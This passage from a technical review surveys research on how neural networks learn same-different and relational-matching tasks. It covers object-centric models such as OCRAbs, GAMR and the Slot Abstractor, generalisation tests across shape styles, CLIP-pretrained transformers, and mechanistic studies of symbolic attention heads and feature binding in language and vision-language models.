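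aₖₙ = exp(qₖ · kₙ / √D) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ · kₙ / √D)

where D is the length of the vectors. The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the slots compete for each location. Ordinary self-attention would instead divide each query's attention among the locations. Each slot then averages the values of the locations it has won, weighted by its shares, and uses the result to update itself. OCRAbs repeats this three times.

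The method needs no labels for object locations. In a separate training stage, a decoder turns each slot into an image and a mask, and the masked images together must reproduce the original. Different slots come to represent different objects, presumably because a single vector can describe one object more easily than parts of several.

OCRAbs uses the final shares to calculate two vectors for each slot. zₖ averages the image features in the slot's region, and mₖ averages their positions. Convolutional filters respond to a star in much the same way wherever it is, so zₖ should change little when the star moves, unlike the ESBN's embeddings.

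For each pair of slots, the model then forms a relation vector:

rₖⱼ = (zₖW · zⱼW)u + mₖP + mⱼP

The learned matrix W selects the features that matter for the comparison. The dot product is a single number, which the learned vector u turns into a vector. The last two terms use another learned matrix, P, to tag the relation with the positions of the two objects. A transformer reads the relation vectors for all pairs and produces the answer. OCRAbs also uses TCN but has no external memory.

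The formula uses the same W for both objects, and so avoids the separate learned maps that had stopped CoRelNet from generalising.

*Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) later combined slot attention with the Abstractor. The model compares the slots' feature vectors to set the attention weights, but passes on only the position vectors, which replace the Abstractor's symbols. Its several attention heads can each learn a different comparison, whereas OCRAbs has only one.

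The table shows test accuracy in percent on the four character tasks with 95 characters held out. Each image contained all the characters of a problem, or of a problem with one answer option filled in, and each character was shifted by up to five pixels.

| Model | Same-different | RMTS | Distribution-of-three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Abstractor | 96.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
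| OCRAbs | 88.0 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| GAMR | 83.5 | 72.2 | 68.6 | 66.2 |
| Slots with a transformer | 68.5 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| Slots with a relation network | 77.3 | 61.6 | 52.1 | 66.0 |
| Slots with the ESBN | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.6 | 50.3 |
| Slots with CoRelNet | 50.5 | 49.8 | 26.8 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.6 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |

Simply attaching slot attention to the ESBN or CoRelNet did not work. Webb and colleagues attribute this mainly to the random order of the slots, which prevents the networks from keeping track of which score belongs to which pair. The order can matter even in the same-different task, where swapping the two objects does not change the answer. There are six slots for two objects, and the others hold background or nothing, so the useful score could be anywhere among the irrelevant ones. The position tags in OCRAbs help the network keep track of the pairs.

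With no characters held out, the transformer that received the slots directly scored between 98% and 100% on all four tasks, slightly higher than OCRAbs on three. As with separate pictures, the relational bottleneck helps mainly when there are few training characters.

Webb and colleagues also trained the models on images of small and medium-sized rubber cubes in four colours and tested them on large metal spheres and cylinders in four other colours. OCRAbs scored 93% on RMTS and 77% on identity rules, while the Slot Abstractor scored 96% and 92%.

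Comparing every pair of objects takes a lot of memory in crowded scenes. Mondal and colleagues used puzzles with up to 144 objects, which would give OCRAbs about 20,000 relation vectors to process. OCRAbs ran out of memory on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. The Slot Abstractor could handle these puzzles, and scored 92% on attribute values between those in training, compared with 79% for the best earlier model. But it scored only 14% on rules about the colour of shapes, a kind of rule absent from training, where guessing would give 12.5%.

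### Which kinds of attention and memory the ablations remove

Vaishnav and Serre compared the full GAMR model with two variants on the SVRT sameness problems. The first variant used self-attention instead of guided attention, and the full model was 11% better in relative terms. The second had neither attention nor memory and applied the relation network to all 64 locations, and the full model was 36% better. No ablation of GAMR removes only the memory bank.

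Vaishnav and Serre conclude that the interplay of attention and memory is critical. But their second variant lacks both, so its lower score does not show that memory contributes anything. The lack of attention alone could explain the lower score, since attention reduces 4,096 pairs of locations to 16 pairs of selected regions.

OCRAbs and the Slot Abstractor provide better evidence about memory. Both outperform GAMR on the character tasks without an external memory, so a network can extend these relations to new items without one, even if it has to find the items first. However, both models hold all the slots at once, so they do not need to store one object while finding the next.

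The ablations of these two models distinguish more clearly between the types of attention. The table again shows accuracy in percent with 95 characters held out.

| Version | OCRAbs, RMTS | OCRAbs, identity rules | Slot Abstractor, RMTS | Slot Abstractor, identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 85.3 | 92.8 | 91.6 | 96.4 |
| Fixed grid instead of slot attention | 56.6 | 84.4 | 49.9 | 86.1 |
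| No separate feature and position vectors | 50.3 | 75.4 | 50.0 | 85.1 |
| No relational bottleneck | 63.6 | 76.6 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| No self-attention | 51.3 | 44.2 | 85.4 | 92.6 |

Without slot attention, the models divided the image into a four-by-four grid and treated each cell as an object. RMTS accuracy fell to or near chance, but both models still scored about 85% on identity rules. The Slot Abstractor also scored 89% on same-different and on distribution-of-three. These three tasks therefore don't require spatial attention. However, the characters are always in rows and columns, so a fixed grid separates them fairly well. The grid would probably do worse with objects scattered across the image.

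How the model learns its slots matters more than whether it has them. When OCRAbs learned slot attention from the reasoning task alone, it scored 59% on RMTS and 53% on identity rules, and the identity rules score is far worse than the fixed grid's. The full model had first learned to reconstruct 180,000 images of other characters. Webb and colleagues excluded the 100 benchmark characters and any close lookalikes from these images, so the test items were still new to the model. But the model had much more experience with characters than the five in its training problems suggest.

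Without self-attention, the Slot Abstractor lost only four to six points, whereas OCRAbs dropped to chance on RMTS. For OCRAbs, however, Webb and colleagues replaced the transformer with a sum of all the relation vectors, which an MLP then processed. Each relation vector is itself the sum of a similarity score and two position tags, so adding the vectors together produces one total for the scores and one for the positions, and the MLP can't tell which score belonged to which pair. A relation network avoids this by applying an MLP to each pair before summing. The drop in OCRAbs therefore reflects this loss of information as well as the missing self-attention.

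The version of the Slot Abstractor that lost little accuracy still had relational cross-attention, so its result does not show that attention between objects is unnecessary either. When Mondal and colleagues changed this cross-attention so that it passed on the objects' features, accuracy fell by 16 points on same-different and by 51 on distribution-of-three. The information that attention passes on seems to matter more than the number of attention layers.

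How the model compares objects also matters. When Webb and colleagues replaced the dot product in OCRAbs with a learned layer that also reduced each pair of objects to one number, the model scored 51% on RMTS and 48% on identity rules. Reducing a pair to one number is therefore not enough for generalisation if the network has to learn the comparison from five characters.

### One style of shape in training, thirteen in the test

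Puebla and Bowers tested whether object-based models can apply the relations to shapes that look different from those used in training. Their four tasks were match-to-sample, same-different, RMTS and second-order same-different, in which a network judges whether two pairs show the same relation. In each task, all the shapes in a problem appear in one image.

All training images contained SVRT outlines. The training sets had 28,000 images each for match-to-sample and same-different, 98,000 for second-order same-different and 196,000 for RMTS. The tests used 13 other styles, such as filled polygons, thicker lines, arrows and connected circles.

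Besides GAMR and OCRAbs, Puebla and Bowers tested slots with a relation network and three models that find objects by other means. Object-Centric Recurrent Attention (OCRA), a different model from OCRAbs, moves a small window over the image. The other two are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and apply self-attention to them. One, the recurrent vision transformer, feeds its output back into itself for several rounds. The other was first trained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with their captions. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the 13 new styles, where chance is 50%.

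| Model | Match-to-sample | Same-different | Second-order same-different | RMTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| OCRA | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| OCRAbs | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| CLIP-pretrained vision transformer | 72.2 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| Recurrent vision transformer | 81.7 | 67.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Slots with a relation network | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

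The object-based models' advantage shrinks as the tasks become more relational. OCRAbs is 18 points ahead of ResNet-50 on match-to-sample, five points ahead on same-different, and no better on the last two tasks. Premack's tasks also get harder for animals and children in the same order.

Some models scored low because they had not learned the tasks, rather than because they failed to generalise. On the last two tasks, the recurrent vision transformer and the slots with a relation network were at chance even on new images in the training style, and OCRA reached only 76% and 63%. The averages for these three models therefore don't measure how well they extend a rule. GAMR and the CLIP-pretrained model did learn both tasks, but they still lost between a quarter and a third of their accuracy on the new styles.

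Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, had reported a similar pattern for the same-different task alone. Slot attention, GAMR and OCRA tended to beat ResNet-50 on the styles where ResNet-50 did worst, but no model did well on all of them.

Finding the objects does not seem to be the main difficulty. Puebla and Bowers mapped which pixels influenced the models' answers. Most of the object-based models relied largely on the pixels of the shapes, even in unfamiliar styles, while ResNet-50 also relied on much of the empty background. Puebla and Bowers conclude that representing objects separately is not enough for relational reasoning.

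In an earlier paper, *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) found that ResNets could classify pairs as same or different, but only when the test images resembled the training images at the level of pixels. They then separated the objects for the network, giving each one to its own copy of the same encoder. This Siamese network was similar to the arrangement that had made the relation easy to learn in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. It improved accuracy on unfamiliar styles, but only partly. So even perfect separation does not guarantee that a network can apply the relation to shapes of a different style.

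### How far the comparison can be trusted

The models in the 2024 comparison differed in their pretraining. ResNet-50 had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the CLIP-pretrained model on an even broader set of images and captions. GAMR, OCRA and most of the others started from scratch. OCRAbs had slots that were pretrained on SVRT images and then kept fixed, so the part that describes each object had trained only on thin outlines and could not adapt. For the tests with 3D objects, Webb and colleagues had pretrained it on 90,000 images of such objects, which may be one reason it did better with new shapes there.

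Dittadi, Papa and colleagues, in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, studied this kind of fragility in several models. When a single object had an unfamiliar colour or texture, the models usually still separated the objects. Changes to the whole image, such as cropping, made the models' representations much less useful for later tasks. Puebla and Bowers's tests change the style of every shape in the image at once, so the comparison step may receive poor descriptions of objects that the model has located correctly.

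The test styles also differ in how hard it is to tell two shapes apart. In the training images, two "different" shapes are unrelated random outlines. In some tests, they are nearly alike. Two rectangles may differ only in height, two straight lines only in length, and two pairs of connected squares only in the corner where they touch. Geiger and colleagues proved that if a network with continuous outputs recognises identical items as the same, it also accepts some that are only very similar. Training on random outlines does not require this tolerance to be small. A network could therefore have learned to compare shapes and still classify two slightly different rectangles as "the same".

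That explanation doesn't explain every failure. GAMR's worst same-different score was on filled polygons, which differ from each other as plainly as the training outlines do. The CLIP-pretrained model did well on that set but poorly on seven of the 13, although an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), had concluded that it learned the relation in a general form. If both models had learned the same rule, we would expect them to do poorly on the same styles. The differences suggest that each model's success depends partly on which kinds of shape its encoder represents well.

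More varied training data did not solve the problem. Puebla and Bowers trained ResNet-50, GAMR and the CLIP-pretrained model on nine styles together and tested them on four others: rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. Accuracy was high on most of the training styles. On the four new ones, GAMR and the CLIP-pretrained model did fairly well at match-to-sample, but all the models were much less accurate on the other three tasks. GAMR was the best overall. Different shapes are most alike in these four styles, and none of the nine training styles was chosen to teach such fine distinctions. Training on these nine styles was therefore not enough, but a training set with more near-identical pairs might be.

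Researchers disagree about how much such failures prove. Puebla told the magazine Nautilus that convolutional networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. Funke, who led the work on *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, agreed that the networks in the 2022 study had not generalised the concept, but warned against claiming that such networks cannot learn it. Santoro, who led the work on the relation network, also cautioned that a lack of evidence for an ability does not prove that a network lacks it.

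The meta-learning results of Gupta and colleagues support the more cautious view. Their convolutional network handled most new styles without a mechanism for finding objects. However, it probably received a few labelled examples of each style first, which the networks of Puebla and Bowers did not, and a few examples could be enough to reset a network's tolerance for small differences.

Newer object-based designs, such as the logic network of Eren and colleagues, have changed how models compare objects more than how they find them. That network and the Slot Abstractor both did well on held-out characters, which have the same format as the training characters. Neither model was included in the test with 13 styles, where GAMR's 79.8% remains the highest same-different average.

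## Same and different in pretrained vision and language models

The CLIP-pretrained vision transformer has no slots, external memory or built-in test for whether two objects match. It did only moderately well on Puebla and Bowers's 13 unfamiliar styles, but Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues had reported much higher scores for the same kind of network in their 2023 paper, *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*.

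### Fine-tuning on one kind of object

Tartaglini and colleagues compared ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, with the convolutional network ResNet-50. Each network started with random weights, weights pretrained on ImageNet, or weights from CLIP training on 400 million captioned images. The researchers then fine-tuned it, training all its weights further on the new task, with 6,400 images of two objects at random positions. They did this separately for four kinds of object: SVRT-style outlines, handwritten characters, coloured shapes with textures, and photographs of real objects. The test objects were always new.

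Both networks stayed at chance on the outlines when trained from random weights. Both were nearly perfect with CLIP pretraining on new objects of the kind they had trained on. The table shows the CLIP-pretrained transformer's median accuracy, in percent over five runs, on the kinds it had not trained on.

| Fine-tuned on | Outlines | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
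| Outlines | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Fine-tuning on plain outlines transferred to all the other image sets, although one of the five runs did much worse than the rest. Fine-tuning on coloured shapes did not transfer to outlines at all. In the coloured set, two "different" objects always differed in shape, colour and texture, so a network could solve every training problem by comparing colours. When Tartaglini and colleagues showed this network two objects with the same colour and texture but different shapes, it classified them as "same" 89% of the time. A network fine-tuned on the same shapes in uniform grey did so 2% of the time. As with the letters O and T, the training data fitted more than one rule, and the network learned one that the researchers did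 not intend.

The transformer also scored between 80% and 90% on realistic 3D scenes it had not been trained on. The two copies of an object in these scenes could differ in rotation and lighting, so the transformer, unlike the ESBN, was not just checking whether the pixels were identical. ResNet-50 did not transfer consistently to these scenes, even with CLIP pretraining.

CLIP already had much of the necessary information before fine-tuning. A simple linear classifier on the output of the unchanged CLIP transformer reached 80% to 100% accuracy, depending on the kind of object. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the variety of CLIP's training images, their number, and captions that contain phrases such as "two of". The captions are probably not essential, because a later study got similar results with DINOv2, a pretraining method that uses images alone.

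### A perceptual stage and a relational stage

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) examined how pretrained transformers compare objects. The researchers fine-tuned the transformers on two tasks, using objects with 16 shapes and 16 colours. One was a same-different task, and the other was a version of RMTS in which the network reports whether two pairs show the same relation. The transformers pretrained with CLIP and DINOv2 scored at least 97% on both.

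In roughly the first half of the CLIP model's layers, the image patches that make up an object mostly attend to one another. Attention then shifts to the other object in the pair and, in RMTS, to the other pair. This matches Premack's two steps for RMTS, labelling each pair and then comparing the labels. But attention patterns don't show which information the network uses to answer, so Lepori and colleagues also changed the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an image.

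The researchers looked for one set of directions in the activations that represents an object's colour and another that represents its shape. Suppose an image contains a red star and a blue star. Replacing only the colour part of the blue star's activations with that of a red object should change the answer from "different" to "same". Such replacements usually worked in the early layers, for both colour and shape, but had no reliable effect from layer 5 on. The early layers thus form a description of each object, with colour and shape stored separately, and later steps use that description.

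For the relational stage, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations to tell whether a pair was "same" or "different", which gave them one direction for each relation. When they added the "different" direction to a "same" pair at layer 5, the network's final answer changed as if the pair were different. Adding the direction that matched the pair's actual relation had little effect. The directions worked for any pair of objects in the test images, so the network has a representation of "same" that doesn't depend on which objects are the same. This partly answers Premack's objection that passing a same-different test may show only a reaction to physical similarity.

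After layer 5, the classifier could still detect the relation, but adding the direction no longer changed the answer. By then the objects' patches attended almost entirely to patches of empty background, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that the processing may have moved to those patches. If so, the network uses them as something like the registers that Puebla and Bowers thought RMTS requires.

The comparison is only partly abstract. A fully general test of equality would work for any two vectors. Lepori and colleagues replaced the colour or shape part of both objects with vectors that matched no real colour or shape. The transformer did well with sums of two familiar vectors and fairly well with blends of two. It did poorly when each number in the vector was drawn separately from the familiar range, and failed with random vectors. Geiger and colleagues' MLP had learned equality between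 random vectors, but it was trained only on such vectors. The transformer's failure may therefore come from the narrow range of vectors in its training.

The same transformer without pretraining scored 77% on same-different and 50% on RMTS after training on a limited set of shape and colour combinations. Its accuracy was no better on the training images, so it had failed to learn the tasks. Lepori and colleagues then added two training goals. One rewarded the network for storing shape and colour separately, and the other for attending first within objects, then within pairs, then between pairs. Either goal raised same-different accuracy to about 94%. RMTS accuracy improved substantially only with both, to 94% on familiar combinations and 77% on new ones. The architecture could therefore support both stages, but this small amount of ordinary training did not produce them.

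### Three kinds of attention head in a language model

In 2025, Yang and colleagues looked for a comparable mechanism in the language model Llama3-70B. They gave it two complete sequences that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two words of a third, and the model had to supply the last word. The words were arbitrary, and none appeared in more than one sequence. The model was right 95% of the time. Its training data had included the words, so unlike the ESBN's tests, this one used new combinations of familiar words rather than held-out items.

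According to Yang and colleagues, three kinds of attention head do the work:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words within a sequence. At the third word of "sun, hat, sun", they attend to the first word and pass on its place in the sequence instead of its identity.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the places from the complete sequences to predict which place the missing word should match.
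3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the word in that place in the unfinished sequence and output it.

The causal tests transfer activations between prompts. For example, one prompt contains "sun, hat, sun" and ends in "cup, tree", so the answer is "cup", the first word of the final pair. Another contains "hat, sun, sun" and ends in "tree, cup", so the answer is again "cup", but it is now the second word of the pair. If a head represents the abstract place of the word to repeat, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to "tree". If the head carried only the answer word, copying its output would not change the answer, because both prompts have the same one.

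Yang and colleagues measured the effect as the increase in the model's score for the expected new answer relative to the old one. If "tree" scored 4 points below "cup" before the transfer and 2 points above it afterwards, the effect would be 6. Only a small share of the heads showed large effects, and these were at the layers and word positions that the hypothesis predicts. In a second test, the researchers identified the retrieval heads by keeping the rule the same and swapping the two words of the unfinished sequence.

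Yang and colleagues also disabled heads of each kind one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects. For all three kinds, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they instead disabled the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to lower the probability as much. They conclude that the three kinds of heads are necessary for the task. This is true of Llama3-70B as trained, but another network might solve the task differently.

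### How the heads compare with the ESBN

| ESBN | Llama3-70B | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Write: a new memory row pairs a key with an image embedding | No special head: each word keeps its own vectors, which also contain its position | The transformer keeps these vectors automatically and has no separate table |
| Lookup: the current embedding retrieves the keys of similar ones | Symbol abstraction heads | The heads use learned comparisons, and some information about the words gets through |
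| Controller: an LSTM works only with keys | Symbolic induction heads | The ESBN learns one rule in training, while Llama infers the rule from the prompt |
| Readout: an output layer gives "same", "different" or an option number | Retrieval heads | Llama goes from a place back to its content, which the 2021 ESBN cannot do |

The ESBN's lookup and the symbol abstraction heads match most closely, since both compare contents and return something that identifies a place. The retrieval heads correspond to the route from key to image, which only the first version of the ESBN had.

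These results give some support to the view that abstract rules call for variable binding. Llama3-70B was not designed to separate roles from the words that fill them, but it learned to, and it fails the task without the heads involved. The results also show that a network can bind variables without a purpose-built memory, although a transformer does have plenty of memory. It keeps a set of vectors for every word in the prompt, adds more with each new word, never overwrites the old ones, and searches them by content. The ESBN's table works in much the same way. Llama lacks the ESBN's strict separation between the two streams, and Yang and colleagues found that the first two kinds of head let through some information about the particular words.

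### How symbolic the mechanism is

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, measured this leakage in three smaller models. She copied the output of the symbolic induction heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. If the heads represent only the rule, the copied output should have the same effect whether or not the two prompts share any words. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA rose to 83% in both cases. In Gemma 2-2B, activations from prompts with different words had about two-thirds of the effect of those from prompts with shared words, and in Qwen 3-4B about half. The variables are therefore more abstract in some models than in others.

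Accuracy also depends on the number of examples in the prompt. Gemma 2-2B completed 17% of ABA sequences correctly after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. Wessel found that the model used largely the same heads regardless of the number of examples, but their effects were up to eight times as large after ten examples as after one. Copying the outputs of all three kinds of head from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. A model can therefore score poorly with few examples even when it already has the mechanism for the task.

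Yang and colleagues had noticed that the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce "function vectors". A function vector is an activation pattern taken from examples of a task. Adding it to another prompt makes the model perform that task. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) interprets such vectors as a form of symbol processing. Wessel tested the connection by adding a function vector for ABA to prompts that contained no examples. Gemma 2-2B then followed ABA 86% of the time instead of 1%. With nine retrieval heads disabled, this fell to 13%, so the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule supplied by the vector into a word.

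Ordinary induction heads would be a simpler explanation, but they do not explain the results for Llama3-70B well. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The words of the unfinished sequence never occur earlier in the prompt, so there is nothing to copy. A head's score as an ordinary induction head was also almost unrelated to its score as a symbolic one (a correlation of 0.13). *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ordinary induction heads as a unifying account of how language models pick up patterns from a prompt, but leaves open whether they can handle abstract relations.

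*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that networks contain symbolic structure but rejects the conclusion that successful networks must implement symbol systems. It found that the representations of many models resemble tensor product representations, which combine a vector for each role with a vector for whatever fills it, but that the networks match symbol systems only approximately. An approximate match seems the better description of Llama3-70B, Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B, given their leakage.

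### Symbol-like mechanisms without attention

All these models are transformers, so they can't show whether the mechanism depends on attention. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on a similar task, in which a complete sequence comes before the unfinished one. They calculated the average activations for ABA prompts and for ABB prompts, then subtracted one average from a new prompt's activations and added the other. The "flip rate" is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the opposite rule's answer.

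With 10,000 symbols, the flip rate was 100% in an ordinary transformer and about 90% in one that compared items with a small learned network instead of the dot product. A plain MLP also had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. With only 50 symbols, the transformer's flip rate was zero when it first became accurate.

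Li and Webb also varied how many symbols appeared in only one role during training, such as always in place A, and then reversed these roles in the test. When all the training symbols were restricted this way, networks trained with 100 symbols failed, but the MLP trained with 10,000 made no errors.

The flip rate is weaker evidence for the MLP than for the transformer. In the transformer, Li and Webb changed the activations at a single word, but an MLP has no separate activations for each word, so they had to change its whole hidden state. The result shows that the MLP represents which rule applies independently of the particular symbols, but it doesn't show how the MLP connects places with symbols. Even the transformers reproduced only one of the three kinds of heads, the symbol abstraction heads. Instead of using the other two, they gradually rotated their representations of the two candidate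 words, depending on the rule, until the right one was in the position the output layer reads from.

A second task tested binding more directly. Given a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network had to answer "tall". The pairings were new each time, so the network could not rely on what it had learned about particular words. The MLP and the transformer again both had a flip rate of 100%. A network with neither attention nor external memory can therefore link items temporarily, at least when the input has a short, fixed length.

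Less is known about large models without attention. Mamba, a type of language model, compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, much as an LSTM does. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports that Mamba also forms abstract representations of a task from examples in the prompt, though recognising a task is different from recognising that two items match. The paper predicts, but does not show, that Mamba will have more trouble than transformers in keeping many separate pairings apart, because the pairings all share one state.

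### Binding errors in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, face a further binding problem because they have to track which colour belongs to which shape. A model that registers "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" without linking them cannot distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found many such errors in the leading models of that year. When the models had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped with more. Accuracy stayed perfect with up to 50 other objects when the target was the only green one. The models also made more mistakes describing scenes whose objects shared features. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow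 triangle can report a yellow X.

They then gave the models RMTS problems, in which the correct pair matched the source pair both in whether its two objects had the same colour and in whether they had the same shape. The three pairs appeared either together in one image or in separate images. The table shows the models' 2024 accuracy on 200 problems, in percent.

| Model | RMTS, one image | RMTS, separate images | Naming the relations, one image | Naming the relations, separate images |
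|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91 | 99 | 80 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 100 | 88 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 99 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56 | 60 | 84 | 89 |

Separating the pairs helped GPT-4v, just as separating the objects had helped the convolutional networks of Kim and colleagues. Campbell and colleagues conclude that poor results on visual analogies may come from difficulty with scenes of several objects rather than an inability to process relations. Gemini Ultra 1.5's results do not fit this explanation very well. The model listed all the objects' features correctly in both conditions but still chose the right pair only slightly more often than chance, so comparing the relations was probably difficult in itself.

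Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced binding errors to a mechanism in Qwen2-VL-7B. When this model describes an object, some of its attention heads first compute the object's location, and later heads use that location to retrieve its colour and shape. The location serves as a pointer, like the ESBN's keys, but it refers to a place in the image instead of a step in a sequence. To test this, Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations for two locations and used it to swap the pointers of two objects. When asked for one object's colour, the model then gave the other's in 93% to 99% of cases.

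The pointers were weaker when objects shared features. In a grid of 16 objects, the model identified the missing object 79% of the time when the objects were distinct, but only 59% of the time when they shared colours and shapes. Replacing the weak pointers with averages from the easier images raised the lower figure to 70%, so weak pointers caused about half of the extra errors.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) argues that vision and vision-language models still bind features much worse than the brain does. But the studies it cites for this date from 2023 to 2025, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

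### Relational matching in 2026

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent RMTS results, from models that were current in spring 2026. Each problem shows two sample scenes with the same pattern, such as small, large, small, and gives both the same made-up name. The model then chooses which of two other scenes should also get that name. One has the same pattern with new objects, and the other has objects from the samples in a different pattern. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the table gives the percentage of problems in which each model chose the scene with the same pattern.

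| Model | Direct answer | With a prompt to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32 | 83 |

The scores below 50% show a preference for matching objects, which young children share. As with the four-year-olds in Kroupin and Carey's study, this preference does not mean that the ability is missing, since a short prompt completely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's choices. The largest models are still not perfect on every relation, and GPT-5.4 chose the relational match 82.5% of the time when the scenes had to match in number.

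Larger open models chose the relation much more often. The smallest Gemma 4 chose it in 26% of problems and the largest in 100%. Small random changes to the colours and sizes, which left a red object recognisably red, lowered the rate from about 75% to 50% in Gemma-4-E4B but only from about 100% to 92% in the larger Gemma-4-26B. The larger model evidently doesn't need exact copies to recognise a repeated colour or size.

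Minegishi and colleagues found two competing processes inside the open models. Early layers group the scenes by their objects. In models whose answers favor the relation, later layers group the scenes by pattern instead, but this second grouping never appears in the smallest Qwen3.5 model. Disabling just three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. With the same heads disabled, accuracy returned to 100% when the model reasoned in writing before answering.

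Written reasoning is close to an external memory. The model writes down the pattern it found in the samples and reads it back when it examines the two choices, which again follows Premack's two steps. Written reasoning can make up for missing relational heads, but the largest Gemma 4 and InternVL3 models reached 100% without it.
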